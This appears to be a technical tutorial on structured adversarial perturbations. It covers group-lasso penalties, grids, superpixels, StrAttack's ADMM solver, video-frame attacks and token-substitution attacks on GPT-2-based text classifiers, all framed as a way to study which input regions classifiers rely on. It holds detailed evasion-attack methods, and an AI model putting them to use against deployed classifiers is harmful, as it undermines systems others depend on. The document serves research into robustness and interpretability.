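# Structured adversarial perturbations and what they reveal about the input regions a classifier relies on

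## Adversarial perturbations and three meanings of reliance on a region

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a trained classifier give a wrong label. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice could change the label a neural network gave it. Much of the work since then treats this as a security problem. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists it under evasion attacks, in which an attacker modifies the inputs to a finished system so that they still resemble the originals but produce the output the attacker wants.

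A smaller line of research uses the same perturbations to study which parts of an image a classifier relies on. If a slight change to one patch of a photograph changes the classifier's label from "ladybug" to "leaf beetle", the classifier may rely on that part of the photograph. The perturbations suited to this purpose are structured, meaning that they change a few compact patches and leave the rest of the image unchanged. Inferring reliance from the position of a patch requires care, because a classifier can rely on a region in at least three senses, and a perturbation directly measures only one of them.

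### The classifier and its gradient

A classifier receives a colour photograph of h by w pixels as a vector x with 3hw entries, which are the red, green and blue values of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The network computes a raw score for each class from x. These scores are called logits and written Z(x), and the class with the highest logit is the predicted label. The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. For example, if there are only three classes and a photograph of a ladybug gets the logits 5 for "ladybug", 3 for "leaf beetle" and 1 for "newt", the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

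A loss is a number that falls as the output gets closer to some goal. During training, the goal is the correct label, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and lowers the loss by changing the picture. If the goal is "leaf beetle", one usable loss is the highest of the other logits minus the leaf-beetle logit, here 5 − 3 = 2. When this loss drops below zero, the label changes to "leaf beetle".

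The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the rate at which the loss changes as each colour value in the picture rises. Computing it exactly requires the network's architecture and weights, so most methods in this field are white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system. Someone studying their own classifier already has that knowledge. Images also suit the technique because, as NIST points out, their domain is continuous and gradient-based optimisation applies to them directly.

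### The attack problem

Write δ for the perturbation, t for the wrong label that the attack aims at, L for the loss and D for a penalty on the perturbation's size. The basic problem is

minimise over δ: L(x + δ, t) + λ·D(δ), with every entry of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The positive number λ sets the trade-off between causing misclassification and keeping the perturbation small. Recent papers on structured attacks still start from this form, including *GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2025) and *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025). An earlier paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), puts a weight c on the loss instead, which gives the same problem with λ = 1/c. A structured attack differs from an ordinary one mainly in D, which penalizes changes to whole groups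 of pixels at a time.

Limiting pixel values to between 0 and 1 keeps the result a valid image. Image files store only 256 levels per colour, so the attack has to round its final answer, and rounding can make a very small perturbation stop working. Carlini and Wagner repaired such cases by changing one pixel value at a time until the attack worked again.

A targeted attack fixes the label t in advance, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. Heshmati and colleagues, for example, run an untargeted attack by setting t at each step to the most probable wrong label. Targeted results depend heavily on the choice of target, so papers commonly report three cases. The average case draws the target at random from the incorrect labels. For the best and worst cases, the experimenter attacks every incorrect label, or a sample of them when there are a thousand classes, and reports the easiest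 and the hardest.

The number of pixels an attack must change can vary greatly with the target label. When Carlini and Wagner minimised the number of altered pixels on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, they needed on average 48 pixels to produce any wrong label, 410 to produce a randomly chosen one and 5,200 to produce the least likely one. The set of changed pixels, called the support of the perturbation, therefore depends on both the photograph and the target.

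Most attacks use one of four measures of size, or a combination of them, for D. An example of a perturbation with four values is δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0).

- The ℓ0 norm counts the non-zero entries: 2.
- The ℓ1 norm adds up their absolute values: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value: 0.4.

(For colour images, some papers compute ℓ0 by counting pixels and others by counting colour values, which can triple the figure.) The vector (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) also has an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, but it changes all four entries a little, whereas δ changes two entries a lot. An ℓ2 penalty is the same for both, which is a serious defect for someone who wants to know where the change falls.

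### Why an ordinary perturbation is hard to read

The Carlini–Wagner attack is the usual point of comparison for structured methods. Its ℓ2 version minimises the squared ℓ2 norm of δ plus c times the loss

f(x′) = max( highest logit other than t − logit of t, −κ ),

where x′ is the perturbed picture and κ sets how far the target must lead before the loss stops falling. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0, so the search has no reason to go further once the target draws level. They arrived at this loss by trying seven. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, did worst, and the best and worst choices differed by a factor of about three in the quality of the result. Their explanation is that the gradient of a cross-entropy loss is tiny around the original picture and grows steeply on the way to the adversarial one. A weight c large enough to start the search is then far too large later on, and the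 search stops caring about size. The logit gap changes almost linearly along that path, so a single c can serve throughout.

To keep pixels valid, the attack writes each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over w. It runs Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, from several random starting points near the picture. It repeats the search with different values of c and looks for the smallest value for which the attack succeeds.

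Perturbations made this way change almost every part of the image by a small amount. A linear approximation explains why. If m is the logit gap to close and g is the gradient of that gap, the shortest δ in the ℓ2 norm that closes it is −m·g/‖g‖₂², ignoring the limits on pixel values. This δ changes each colour value in proportion to its gradient. Xu, Liu and colleagues measured the effect in *Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018) on Inception v3, whose inputs hold 268,203 colour values. With random targets, the Carlini–Wagner perturbation changed 263,140 of them on average, about 98%. The largest single change averaged 0.03, or fewer than 8 of the 256 levels. Their structured attack, StrAttack, changed 52,328 values, about a fifth of the total, though with a larger ℓ2 norm (1.06 against 0.68). Solvers from 2025 have reduced the number of changed values further.

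Other ordinary attacks are no easier to interpret. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019), a second paper from the same group, observes that methods that follow only the sign of the gradient change every pixel. Carlini and Wagner gave ImageNet photographs any label they chose by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. A map of where such a perturbation falls therefore covers the whole photograph.

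Xu and colleagues kept only the strongest changes in the Carlini–Wagner perturbations, cutting them down to the same ℓ0 norm as their structured ones, and ran the classifier again. Only 6.7% still produced the wrong label, though they do not specify which of their three datasets this figure comes from. The faint changes that a viewer would dismiss as background were therefore needed in most cases, and the bright spots in a heat map of an ordinary perturbation usually do not have the same effect on their own.

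The 6.7% result shows only that sparsity has to be part of the search itself, because trimming a perturbation afterwards breaks the attack. With κ at 0, the search stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves no margin, so removing almost any useful part of the perturbation should change the label back. Trimming also doesn't readjust the remaining pixels to make up for the loss. A new search over those pixels alone might well have succeeded.

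Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack searches for a small set of pixels to change. It runs the ℓ2 attack, multiplies each pixel's change by its gradient to estimate how much that pixel contributed, and freezes the least useful pixel at its original value. It repeats this with the remaining pixels until the ℓ2 attack fails, then returns the last set that worked. However, Heshmati and colleagues note that enforcing sparsity pixel by pixel generally produces scattered changes that do not form coherent areas. This is the reason for penalising neighbouring pixels together.

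### Sensitivity, necessity and sufficiency

If the search returns a compact patch, what does that show about the classifier? We can use the ladybug photograph again and call some region of it R.

R is sensitive if a small change inside it can change the photograph's label. The measure of sensitivity is the size of the smallest δ that is zero outside R and makes the label something other than "ladybug"; the smaller that δ, the more sensitive the region. R is necessary if the classifier no longer labels the photograph "ladybug" when R is filled with something neutral, such as black, and the rest is left unchanged. R is sufficient if the classifier still labels the photograph "ladybug" when everything outside R is filled in the same way.

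The last two definitions follow Kelly and Chockler's *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), which also requires that no smaller part of R satisfies the definition. In their example, the network ResNet50 correctly labels a photograph of a ladybug with a confidence of 0.46. It still answers "ladybug" when shown only a small set of the photograph's pixels on a black background. Blacking out a set that is both sufficient and necessary changes the answer to "leaf beetle". Across three classifiers and three datasets, their method found sufficient sets averaging about 4% of the image.

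Sufficiency is also fragile, because restoring more of the original image can change the label. When Kelly and Chockler restored a few more of the ladybug's original pixels to the sufficient set (the paper gives both 10 and 20 as the number), the label became "adolescent newt", although the complete photograph is labeled a ladybug. A sufficient region also need not be necessary. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) shows that the rest of the picture may hold important features too.

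Sensitivity can differ from both of the other meanings of reliance. Suppose a classifier receives just two numbers, the brightness a of the ladybug's shell and the brightness b of the leaf it sits on, and its ladybug logit minus its leaf-beetle logit is 2a − 10b − 0.3. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.05, the difference is 1.0 and the label is "ladybug".

| | Shell | Leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Change that brings the two labels level | −0.5 | +0.1 |
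| Label with this region black | leaf beetle | ladybug |
| Label with everything else black | ladybug | leaf beetle |

The shell is necessary and sufficient for the ladybug label and the leaf is neither, but the classifier is five times as sensitive to the leaf. The shortest ℓ2 perturbation changes the leaf by about 0.096 and the shell by about 0.019, and a penalty on the number of altered regions does not favor the shell. Someone who used the perturbation to identify what makes this picture a ladybug would therefore choose the leaf instead of the shell.

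Part of the difference is that the experimenter fixes the replacement values beforehand in a test of necessity, while an attack searches for the values that most disrupt the classification. Those values may add evidence for another class without removing any for the original one. In one example from Xu and colleagues, an attack on a photograph of an ostrich targets the class "unicycle", and the perturbed area matches the frame of a unicycle. The match is some evidence of where a unicycle could go in the image, but much weaker evidence of what led the classifier to label it an ostrich.

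Papers use these terms differently, which makes them easy to confuse. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* describes a body of work that calls features necessary if altering them changes the prediction, and that links such features to adversarial examples. Kelly and Chockler list a similar concept, the contrastive explanation, which is a minimal set of features for which some assignment of values changes the prediction. If the change to those values is limited in size, this is nearly the same as sensitivity.

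Filling in a region also has a weakness, because the answer can depend on the filling. In the example, replacing the leaf with a mid-grey of 0.3 instead of black flips the label to "leaf beetle", so the leaf becomes necessary. One remedy is to average the output over many fillings from a chosen distribution, as *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* does, but the answer can then depend on the distribution.

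A successful perturbation proves that a change of a certain size in a certain place is enough to change the label. Its size is only an upper bound on the smallest change that would work, since a better search might find a smaller one. To support a claim about reliance, an investigator first chooses the groups of pixels and the penalty, solves for the perturbation, and checks that the search succeeded. The investigator can then interpret the pattern, but the interpretation still needs its own test, such as undoing the perturbation region by region or confining it to a region chosen in advance.

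## Choosing the groups of pixels and the penalty

To penalise changes to neighbouring pixels together, an investigator first has to decide how to group the pixels and how heavily to penalise changes to each group. Both decisions affect where the perturbation falls, so the position or shape of a patch in the result may depend on the grouping as well as on the classifier.

### Penalties on groups

Suppose that an investigator divides the entries of the perturbation δ into m groups, and let δ₁, …, δₘ stand for the parts of δ in each group. The group lasso is the sum of the groups' ℓ2 norms:

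‖δ₁‖₂ + ‖δ₂‖₂ + … + ‖δₘ‖₂.

Yuan and Lin introduced the group lasso penalty in 2006 to select variables in groups in regression. Some papers call it the ℓ2,1 norm, because it takes an ℓ2 norm inside each group and an ℓ1 norm, here a plain sum, across groups. The ℓ2 norm doesn't favour setting individual entries in a changed group to exactly zero, so a group usually changes as a whole or not at all. The main alternative is to count the groups that contain any change. Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021) penalise this count, which they write as ‖δ‖₂,₀, in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*.

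Comparing two perturbations, each with four changes of 0.5, shows what these penalties add. The first has all four changes in one group, and the second has one change in each of four groups.

| Measure | All in one group | One in each of four groups |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 norm | 4 | 4 |
| ℓ1 norm | 2 | 2 |
| ℓ2 norm | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ norm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group lasso | 1 | 2 |
| Non-zero groups | 1 | 4 |

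The four ordinary norms are identical for the two arrangements. The group lasso doubles when the changes are spread out, and the count quadruples.

The two group penalties also differ in that halving every change halves the group lasso but doesn't affect the count. The group lasso is the same for one group with an ℓ2 norm of 1 as for two groups with norms of 0.5 each, whereas the count is lower for the single group. StrAttack, from Xu and colleagues, adds the squared ℓ2 norm of the whole perturbation to the group lasso, with suggested weights of 1 and 2 respectively. The total penalty is then 1 + 2 = 3 for the single group and 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 for the pair. If both groups influence the label equally, minimising this total favours spreading the change over both.

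The count is harder to minimise because it jumps between whole numbers and has no useful gradient. Solvers therefore smooth it or set weak groups to zero.

### Colour values, pixels and fixed squares

The smallest group is a single colour value. The group lasso is then the ℓ1 norm, and the count of nonzero groups is the ℓ0 norm. This choice assumes nothing about the image's spatial structure, and it treats the red and green values of one pixel as no more closely related than two values in opposite corners. The next larger group contains the three colour values of one pixel.

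Even grouping the colour values of each pixel together changes the result. Heshmati and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on the network ResNet152 with and without this grouping, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The attack changed 141 values in 131 pixels when it penalised single colour values, and 256 values in 98 pixels when it penalised whole pixels. Each version did better on the quantity it penalised, so the fewest changes that fool the classifier depend on the unit chosen.

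Fixed squares are the first choice that involves neighbouring pixels. Xu and colleagues define them with a sliding mask, a square of r by r pixels that covers all three colours and moves across the picture in steps of S pixels, called the stride. Along a side of length W, the mask has

(W − r)/S + 1

positions. When S equals r, the squares tile the picture without overlapping. For ImageNet, Xu and colleagues use r = S = 13 on pictures with 299 pixels to a side, which gives (299 − 13)/13 + 1 = 23 positions each way and 23 × 23 = 529 groups. Each group holds 13 × 13 × 3 = 507 colour values. For the small pictures of CIFAR-10, which are 32 pixels wide, they use 2 × 2 squares, which gives 256 groups.

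StrAttack changed 52,328 values on average. Each group contains 507 values, so these changes take up at least 103 of the 529 squares, which is a large area to describe as a few regions. The squared ℓ2 term probably contributes to this, since it favours spreading the perturbation out.

### How the grid limits the conclusion

With a fixed grid, the mask size limits how precisely a perturbation can show which regions matter to the classifier. If a bird's eye and the feathers around it lie in the same 13 × 13 square, the perturbation changes them together, so its position cannot show which of them mattered. A smaller mask gives finer detail but weaker grouping. At r = 1, each pixel is its own group, and the changes are scattered again. If the mask is as large as the image, all the pixels form a single group, and the group lasso becomes the ordinary ℓ2 norm, which spreads the change across the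 whole image.

The group lasso also depends on where the grid starts. Suppose that the four changes of 0.5 form a 2 × 2 block and that the groups are 2 × 2 squares. If the block coincides with a square, the group lasso is 1. If the grid moves one pixel down and one pixel to the right, each change lands in a different square and the group lasso is 2, although the perturbation and its effect on the classifier are the same. Squares of 13 × 13 pixels have 169 possible starting points, and neither the photograph nor the classifier gives a reason to prefer one of them.

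Changing an object that straddles several squares therefore incurs a larger penalty. In the 2 × 2 example, if the classifier responds linearly and equally to all four pixels, the same penalty allows twice as much change in the logits when the block fits inside one square as when it sits on a corner where four squares meet. The search may then select a feature that fits the grid over one that sits on a corner, even if the classifier is more sensitive to the one on the corner. The straight edges of a patch in the result are the edges of the squares, so they don't show where the relevant feature ends.

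One check is to repeat the search with the grid shifted and see which areas recur. *Structured Variable Selection with Sparsity-Inducing Norms* (2009) describes a related procedure for regression, which solves the problem separately for several sets of groups and keeps only the variables that every solution selects. With an attack, perturbing only the pixels common to all the solutions might not change the label, so the investigator would have to run a new search confined to those pixels.

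The classifier can also produce blocks in the perturbation. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts its input into square patches, and Heshmati and colleagues show one photograph of a chickadee in which the perturbation follows those patches even when the penalty treats each pixel separately. Running the pixel-wise version alongside the grouped one is an easy way to check for this.

### Overlapping squares

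If the stride is smaller than the mask, neighbouring squares share pixels. On a 4 × 4 picture with a 2 × 2 mask, a stride of 2 gives four groups and a stride of 1 gives nine. With a stride of 1, every 2 × 2 block is a group, so the starting point no longer seems to matter, but the overlap causes other complications.

One effect of overlap is that the penalty for changing a pixel depends on how many groups contain it. In the 4 × 4 picture with nine groups, a corner pixel belongs to one group, any other edge pixel to two and a central pixel to four. Changing a single pixel by 0.5 therefore adds 0.5 to the group lasso penalty if the pixel is in a corner and 2 if it is in the centre. *Structured Variable Selection with Sparsity-Inducing Norms* points out that the group weights have to allow for this repeated penalty, and *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) warns that careful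 weighting matters much more for overlapping groups than for disjoint ones.

In larger pictures, the imbalance is confined to the borders as long as the mask size is a multiple of the stride. But Xu and colleagues tested overlap with a 3 × 3 mask and a stride of 2. Away from the borders, a quarter of the pixels then belong to one group, half to two and a quarter to four. The penalty for changing a single pixel is therefore four times as large at some pixels as at their diagonal neighbours, a difference unrelated to the image. The mask also doesn't fit the 32-pixel width exactly, since the number of positions along each side would be (32 − 3)/2 + 1 = 15.5.

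Overlap also changes which supports are possible. Setting a group to zero leaves disjoint groups whole but removes the pixels it shares with overlapping ones. *Group Lasso with Overlaps* (2011) explains that when groups overlap, the support is what remains after removing a union of groups, and it need not consist of whole groups.

That paper proposes a different penalty, the latent group lasso, for selecting whole groups. It writes the solution as a sum of pieces, one for each group, and penalises the pieces, so the support tends to be a union of groups. StrAttack instead gives each group its own copy of the perturbation but requires all the copies to agree, which amounts to the ordinary penalty, so its patches may not consist of complete masks. The copies also multiply the storage it needs by the number of groups.

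The ordinary behaviour is sometimes useful. *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2011) shows that suitable groups can restrict the support to rectangles. For instance, if the groups are strips running inwards from the four sides of the picture, removing any selection of them leaves a rectangle or nothing. This restriction suits a picture in which the investigator expects one compact region, but it would be misleading where the classifier uses two regions far apart.

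In Xu and colleagues' experiments, perturbations were less sparse when the groups overlapped. The average number of changed values rose from 487 to 562 on CIFAR-10 and from 119 to 157 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They attribute the increase to pixels that belong to at least two groups. But the overlapping version used a 3 × 3 mask and the other a 2 × 2 mask, so the increase could be due to overlap, mask size or both.

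Heshmati and colleagues make much heavier use of overlap in their attack, ATOS, with 16 × 16 windows and a stride of 2 on ImageNet. Their penalty is a smoothed count, in which each group adds

1 − exp(−‖δ_G‖₂² / 2σ²),

where δ_G is the part of δ in that group. This is 0 for an unchanged group and approaches 1 for any changed group as σ shrinks.

Counting windows shows why such a penalty favors changes that are close together. Away from the border, a 2 × 2 cell of pixels that lines up with the stride lies in 8 × 8 = 64 windows, wherever it is. Changing the cell next to it as well adds only 8 windows, for a total of 72, because most of the windows containing the second cell already contain a change. Changing a distant cell instead adds 64, for a total of 128. Using the penalty therefore means assuming that a region is compact, but it doesn't fix the region's outline in advance beyond the two-pixel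 steps of the stride. Computation grows with the square of the ratio of window size to stride, which is why Heshmati and colleagues don't use a stride of 1 on large pictures.

Making a perturbation compact requires changing more pixels. On ResNet152, the untargeted group-wise attack changed 666 pixels on average, while the pixel-wise attack changed 98. Most of the pixels in a compact patch are therefore there because including them added little to the penalty, and a minimal attack could leave them unchanged.

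### Superpixels, growing regions and low-rank blocks

Unlike squares, superpixels depend on the image's content. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) defines a superpixel as a set of pixels that are close in both colour and position. The usual algorithm for finding superpixels is SLIC, which measures distance using three colour coordinates and two position coordinates, as *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes. A superpixel can have disconnected parts unless the user requires it to be connected, which one common implementation offers as an option.

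Superpixels avoid cutting an evenly coloured object along arbitrary straight lines, but using them assumes that changes of colour mark the edges of the regions a classifier relies on. That is doubtful for a striped or spotted animal, whose markings fall into separate superpixels. SLIC draws the outlines from the photograph alone, before the attack begins, so only the attack's choice of superpixels gives information about the classifier. A perturbation that follows the edge of a bird's head, for example, is not evidence that the classifier separates the head from the background.

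Zhu and colleagues used superpixels in their homotopy attack and limited the change in each colour value to 0.05. Every attack succeeded, changing on average 8.7 of 423 groups on ImageNet and 5.5 of 80 on CIFAR-10. They suggest that grouped and ungrouped attacks differ because a pixel-wise search can pick out a few very effective pixels that lie off the object, whereas a group-wise search looks for the groups with the largest total effect, which usually cover the object's distinctive parts. This is plausible, but they support it with only a handful of pictures. If it is right, the same classifier and photograph can yield a perturbation on the object or off it, depending on the penalty.

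Counting the changed groups favours large ones, however, because a superpixel of 400 pixels counts the same as one of ten but lets the attack change more pixels. Zhu and colleagues' averages fit this. On CIFAR-10 the attack changed 502 colour values in 5.5 groups, or about 91 per group, while an average superpixel contains only 38. On ImageNet it changed about 890 per group, while an average superpixel contains 634. The attack was therefore choosing superpixels well above the average size, and a large, smooth area may appear in the support partly because SLIC made it large. The group lasso has a similar bias, since a group starts to change only when the ℓ2 norm of its gradient exceeds the penalty weight, and that norm tends to grow with the number of pixels. A higher weight on larger groups can offset this.

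GSE, an attack by Sadiku and colleagues, forms its groups of pixels during the search instead of using preset ones. It lowers the penalty on pixels near those it has already changed and can raise it elsewhere, so regions grow from the first effective pixels. This removes the need for a grid, but the resulting regions depend on which pixels the early steps happen to change and how far the lower penalty reaches.

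Attacks without preset groups also have to be measured differently. Sadiku and colleagues object that Zhu and colleagues' count "heavily relies on the pixel partitioning method", so they instead count every overlapping square patch of a given size that contains a change. The totals are fairer for comparing attacks but easy to misread, because with 8 × 8 patches, a single changed pixel away from the border is counted in 64 patches. Sadiku and colleagues measure the number of separate regions by counting connected clusters of changed pixels.

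The last choice restricts the pattern inside a group as well as its position. It uses the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Any matrix can be written as a sum of layers, where the rows of each layer are all multiples of a single row. The singular values are the strengths of these layers, and the rank is the number of layers needed. Penalising the nuclear norm favours matrices with few layers, much as penalising the ℓ1 norm favours vectors with few non-zero entries.

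The four changes of 0.5 also illustrate this if they fill a single 2 × 2 group. When all four are positive, the two rows are identical, the singular values are 1 and 0, and the nuclear norm is 1. When the bottom-right change is −0.5 instead, both singular values are about 0.71 and the nuclear norm is about 1.41. The group lasso is 1 in both cases.

Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2020), in *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples*, limit the sum of the groups' nuclear norms. They suggest taking the groups from a segmentation of the picture and allow each group its own weight. A single group that covers the whole picture does little to confine the change. On MNIST, such perturbations altered nearly every pixel, by 1 to 5 of the 256 levels. The location of the change therefore still depends on the groups, while the nuclear norm makes the change within them smooth, which looks like blurring.

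Kazemi and colleagues observe that on ImageNet the changes gather around the animal's body and head, but that their layout varies between networks. Using a low-rank penalty means assuming that the relevant change is simple along rows and columns. A diagonal stripe has high rank, so the method is biased against it even if the classifier is very sensitive to it.

### Frames and words

The same penalties apply to any input that divides into parts, and in video a natural group is the frame. *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (Wei, Zhu and Su, 2018) applied the group lasso across the frames of a perturbation to attack classifiers that name the action in a clip. As was common at the time, these classifiers used one network to process each frame and a recurrent network to combine the results in order, retaining information from earlier frames.

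The changes were largest in the early frames and fell to almost zero by the end of the clip, yet the classifier still mislabeled the last frames. Wei and colleagues then chose by hand which frames to change and left the rest of each 40-frame clip clean. Changing the first eight frames fooled the classifier on every test clip. Changing the first four fooled it on 91.8% of clips, and changing only the first fooled it on 59.7%, but the average change had to be much larger when fewer frames were changed.

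They conclude that the recurrent network's memory carries the disturbance forward, and a comparison between networks supports this. When the first 20 frames were changed, the attack's success rate was 100% for the two types of recurrent network with long memory, 95.2% for a plain recurrent network and 87.3% for a version that averaged over the frames. The pattern therefore reflects a real property of the classifier, but it doesn't show that the opening of a clip contains the best evidence of the action. Early frames are easy to attack whatever they show, because a change there can affect everything that follows. Changing only the last eight frames would be a useful comparison.

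In text, the groups are tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. The model represents each token as a vector, called its embedding. *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2022) treats each embedding as one group and penalises the sum of the ℓ2 norms of the changes to the embeddings. Most altered embeddings correspond to no real token, so after each gradient step the attack replaces every embedding with that of the most similar token in the vocabulary. It starts with a heavy penalty and lowers the penalty only if the attack fails.

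Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked classifiers built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 0.4% on news topics and from 97.8% to 1.8% on restaurant and business reviews. In their examples, replacing one word changed the classification. A review that gave "5 stars for history, 0 for food quality and flavor" was reclassified from negative to positive when the 0 became a 1. A news story was reclassified from technology to business when "Linux" became "PC" in both places where it occurred.

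Such results are easy to read in text because the support is a list of words. But a token cannot change by a small amount, so even the smallest replacement may alter the correct answer. In a third example, the classifier must judge whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence states that a vast amphitheatre stages rock concerts, and the second that most rock concerts take place there. Replacing "most" with "many" changes the classifier's answer from "neutral" to "entailment". Sadrizadeh and colleagues count this as a successful attack, but a careful reader might well change their answer too.

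## Solving by splitting the problem: StrAttack and perturbation factorisation

Choosing the groups and the penalty defines an optimisation problem, but plain gradient descent solves it badly. Two early methods therefore split the problem into easier parts. StrAttack gives each term of the problem its own copy of the perturbation. SAPF (2020) separates choosing which values to change from choosing how much to change them.

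### Why plain gradient descent struggles

StrAttack minimises

F(δ) + γ‖δ‖₂² + τ(‖δ₁‖₂ + … + ‖δₘ‖₂),

where F(δ) is the Carlini–Wagner loss at x + δ multiplied by its weight c, and γ and τ are the weights on the size and the group lasso. Every entry of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1, and no entry of δ may be larger in absolute value than a limit ε.

The gradient of ‖δᵢ‖₂ has length 1 however small the changes in the group are, and it doesn't exist at zero, whereas the gradient of a smooth penalty such as ‖δ‖₂² shrinks with the changes. Suppose a group contains a single entry of 0.3, the penalty's weight τ is 2, the step size is 0.1, and the other terms are flat. Each step then moves the entry by 0.2, so it goes from 0.3 to 0.1, then to −0.1, then back to 0.1, and never reaches zero. Smaller steps reduce the oscillation but still leave tiny values in groups that should be empty, so the investigator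 would have to pick a cut-off to decide which groups count as unchanged.

A proximal operator takes a point and returns the best compromise between staying close to that point and lowering the penalty, and the result can be exactly zero. Proximal methods alternate between a gradient step on the smooth terms and a proximal step on the penalty, which works well when there is one penalty and its operator has a formula. StrAttack's problem combines the group lasso with the pixel limits, and applying their proximal operators one after the other does not generally solve the combined step.

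For disjoint groups, the combined operator has no simple formula, but a one-dimensional search for the length of each group's change would find it, so Xu and colleagues go too far in calling it impossible to compute. Overlapping groups are harder. *Smoothing proximal gradient method for general structured sparse regression* (2010) points out that the overlapping penalty has no closed-form proximal operator, even without pixel limits.

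### The four copies in StrAttack

The alternating direction method of multipliers, or ADMM, dates from the 1970s. It gives each awkward term its own copy of the unknown and gradually forces the copies to agree. *An ADMM Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) used it for attacks that penalise ordinary norms. StrAttack extends the idea to groups, with four copies of the perturbation:

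- z goes into the network's loss.
- δ goes into the squared ℓ2 norm.
- y goes into the group lasso.
- w has to obey the pixel limits.

The problem is the same as before if δ = z, y = z and w = z. ADMM builds these equations into a single function, the augmented Lagrangian:

F(z) + γ‖δ‖₂² + τ(‖y₁‖₂ + … + ‖yₘ‖₂) + h(w)
+ uᵀ(δ − z) + vᵀ(y − z) + sᵀ(w − z)
+ (ρ/2)(‖δ − z‖₂² + ‖y − z‖₂² + ‖w − z‖₂²).

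Here h(w) is zero if w satisfies the limits and infinite otherwise. The last line penalises differences between the copies, with weight ρ. The vectors u, v and s are called multipliers and contain one number for each colour value. If a copy keeps differing from z in the same direction, its multiplier grows and increases the penalty on that difference.

Each iteration first holds z fixed and updates the other three copies, δ, w and y. No term contains two of them, so the updates are independent. Completing the square turns the terms that link δ to z into (ρ/2)‖δ − a‖₂² plus a constant, where a = z − u/ρ. The same step penalises the distance between w and b = z − s/ρ, and between y and q = z − v/ρ.

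For δ, setting the derivative 2γδ + ρ(δ − a) to zero gives

δ = ρa/(ρ + 2γ).

With the suggested values ρ = 1 and γ = 1, this divides a by 3. For w, the solution is b with each entry moved to the nearest allowed value. For example, if a pixel is 0.9 and ε is 0.3, its change must lie between −0.3 and 0.1, so an entry of 0.25 becomes 0.1.

The update for y produces the group sparsity. Among vectors of a given length, the one closest to qᵢ points in the same direction as qᵢ, which leaves only the length r of yᵢ to choose. Minimising τr + (ρ/2)(r − ‖qᵢ‖₂)² gives r = ‖qᵢ‖₂ − τ/ρ, or zero if that number is negative. Therefore

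yᵢ = max(0, 1 − τ/(ρ‖qᵢ‖₂))·qᵢ.

If τ/ρ is 0.5, a group of norm 2 shrinks to norm 1.5, which multiplies every change in it by 0.75. A group of norm 0.4 becomes exactly zero.

Xu and colleagues suggest τ = 2 and ρ = 1, so the step subtracts 2 from the norm of each group. Groups can remain nonzero after this step, even though the whole perturbation on ImageNet has an average ℓ2 norm of only 1.06, because q also contains the multiplier. Once the copies agree, −v/ρ adds exactly τ/ρ to the norm of each changed group, and the shrinkage removes it again. In an unchanged group, if we ignore the pixel limits, v converges to the gradient of F over that group, so the penalty weight τ is the threshold that the gradient's norm must exceed for the group to change. Raising τ or lowering c therefore removes groups from the support without any change in the classifier.

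### The step that uses the network

Next, the method holds δ, w and y fixed and updates z. Completing the square again leaves the problem

minimise over z: F(z) + (ρ/2)(‖z − a′‖₂² + ‖z − b′‖₂² + ‖z − q′‖₂²),

where a′ = δ + u/ρ, b′ = w + s/ρ and q′ = y + v/ρ, all computed from the new copies. The network makes an exact solution impractical. StrAttack replaces F by its linear approximation at the current point zₖ and adds (η/2)‖z − zₖ‖₂² to keep the new point nearby. Setting the derivative to zero,

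∇F(zₖ) + η(z − zₖ) + ρ(3z − a′ − b′ − q′) = 0,

and solving for z gives

z = (ηzₖ + ρ(a′ + b′ + q′) − ∇F(zₖ))/(η + 3ρ).

The new z is a weighted average of the old one and the three targets, minus a gradient step. Each iteration needs only one gradient from the network. Xu and colleagues start η at 5 and suggest increasing it with the square root of the iteration number to shorten the steps.

The formula for z in the main text of the paper has a misprint: it omits the primes. An implementation that followed it literally would leave out the newly computed copies and reverse the sign of the multipliers. The appendix has the correct version.

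The iteration ends by updating the multipliers:

u ← u + ρ(δ − z), v ← v + ρ(y − z), s ← s + ρ(w − z).

When the search stops, the copies agree only approximately. The group step creates exact zeros only in y, so it is natural to read the support from y.

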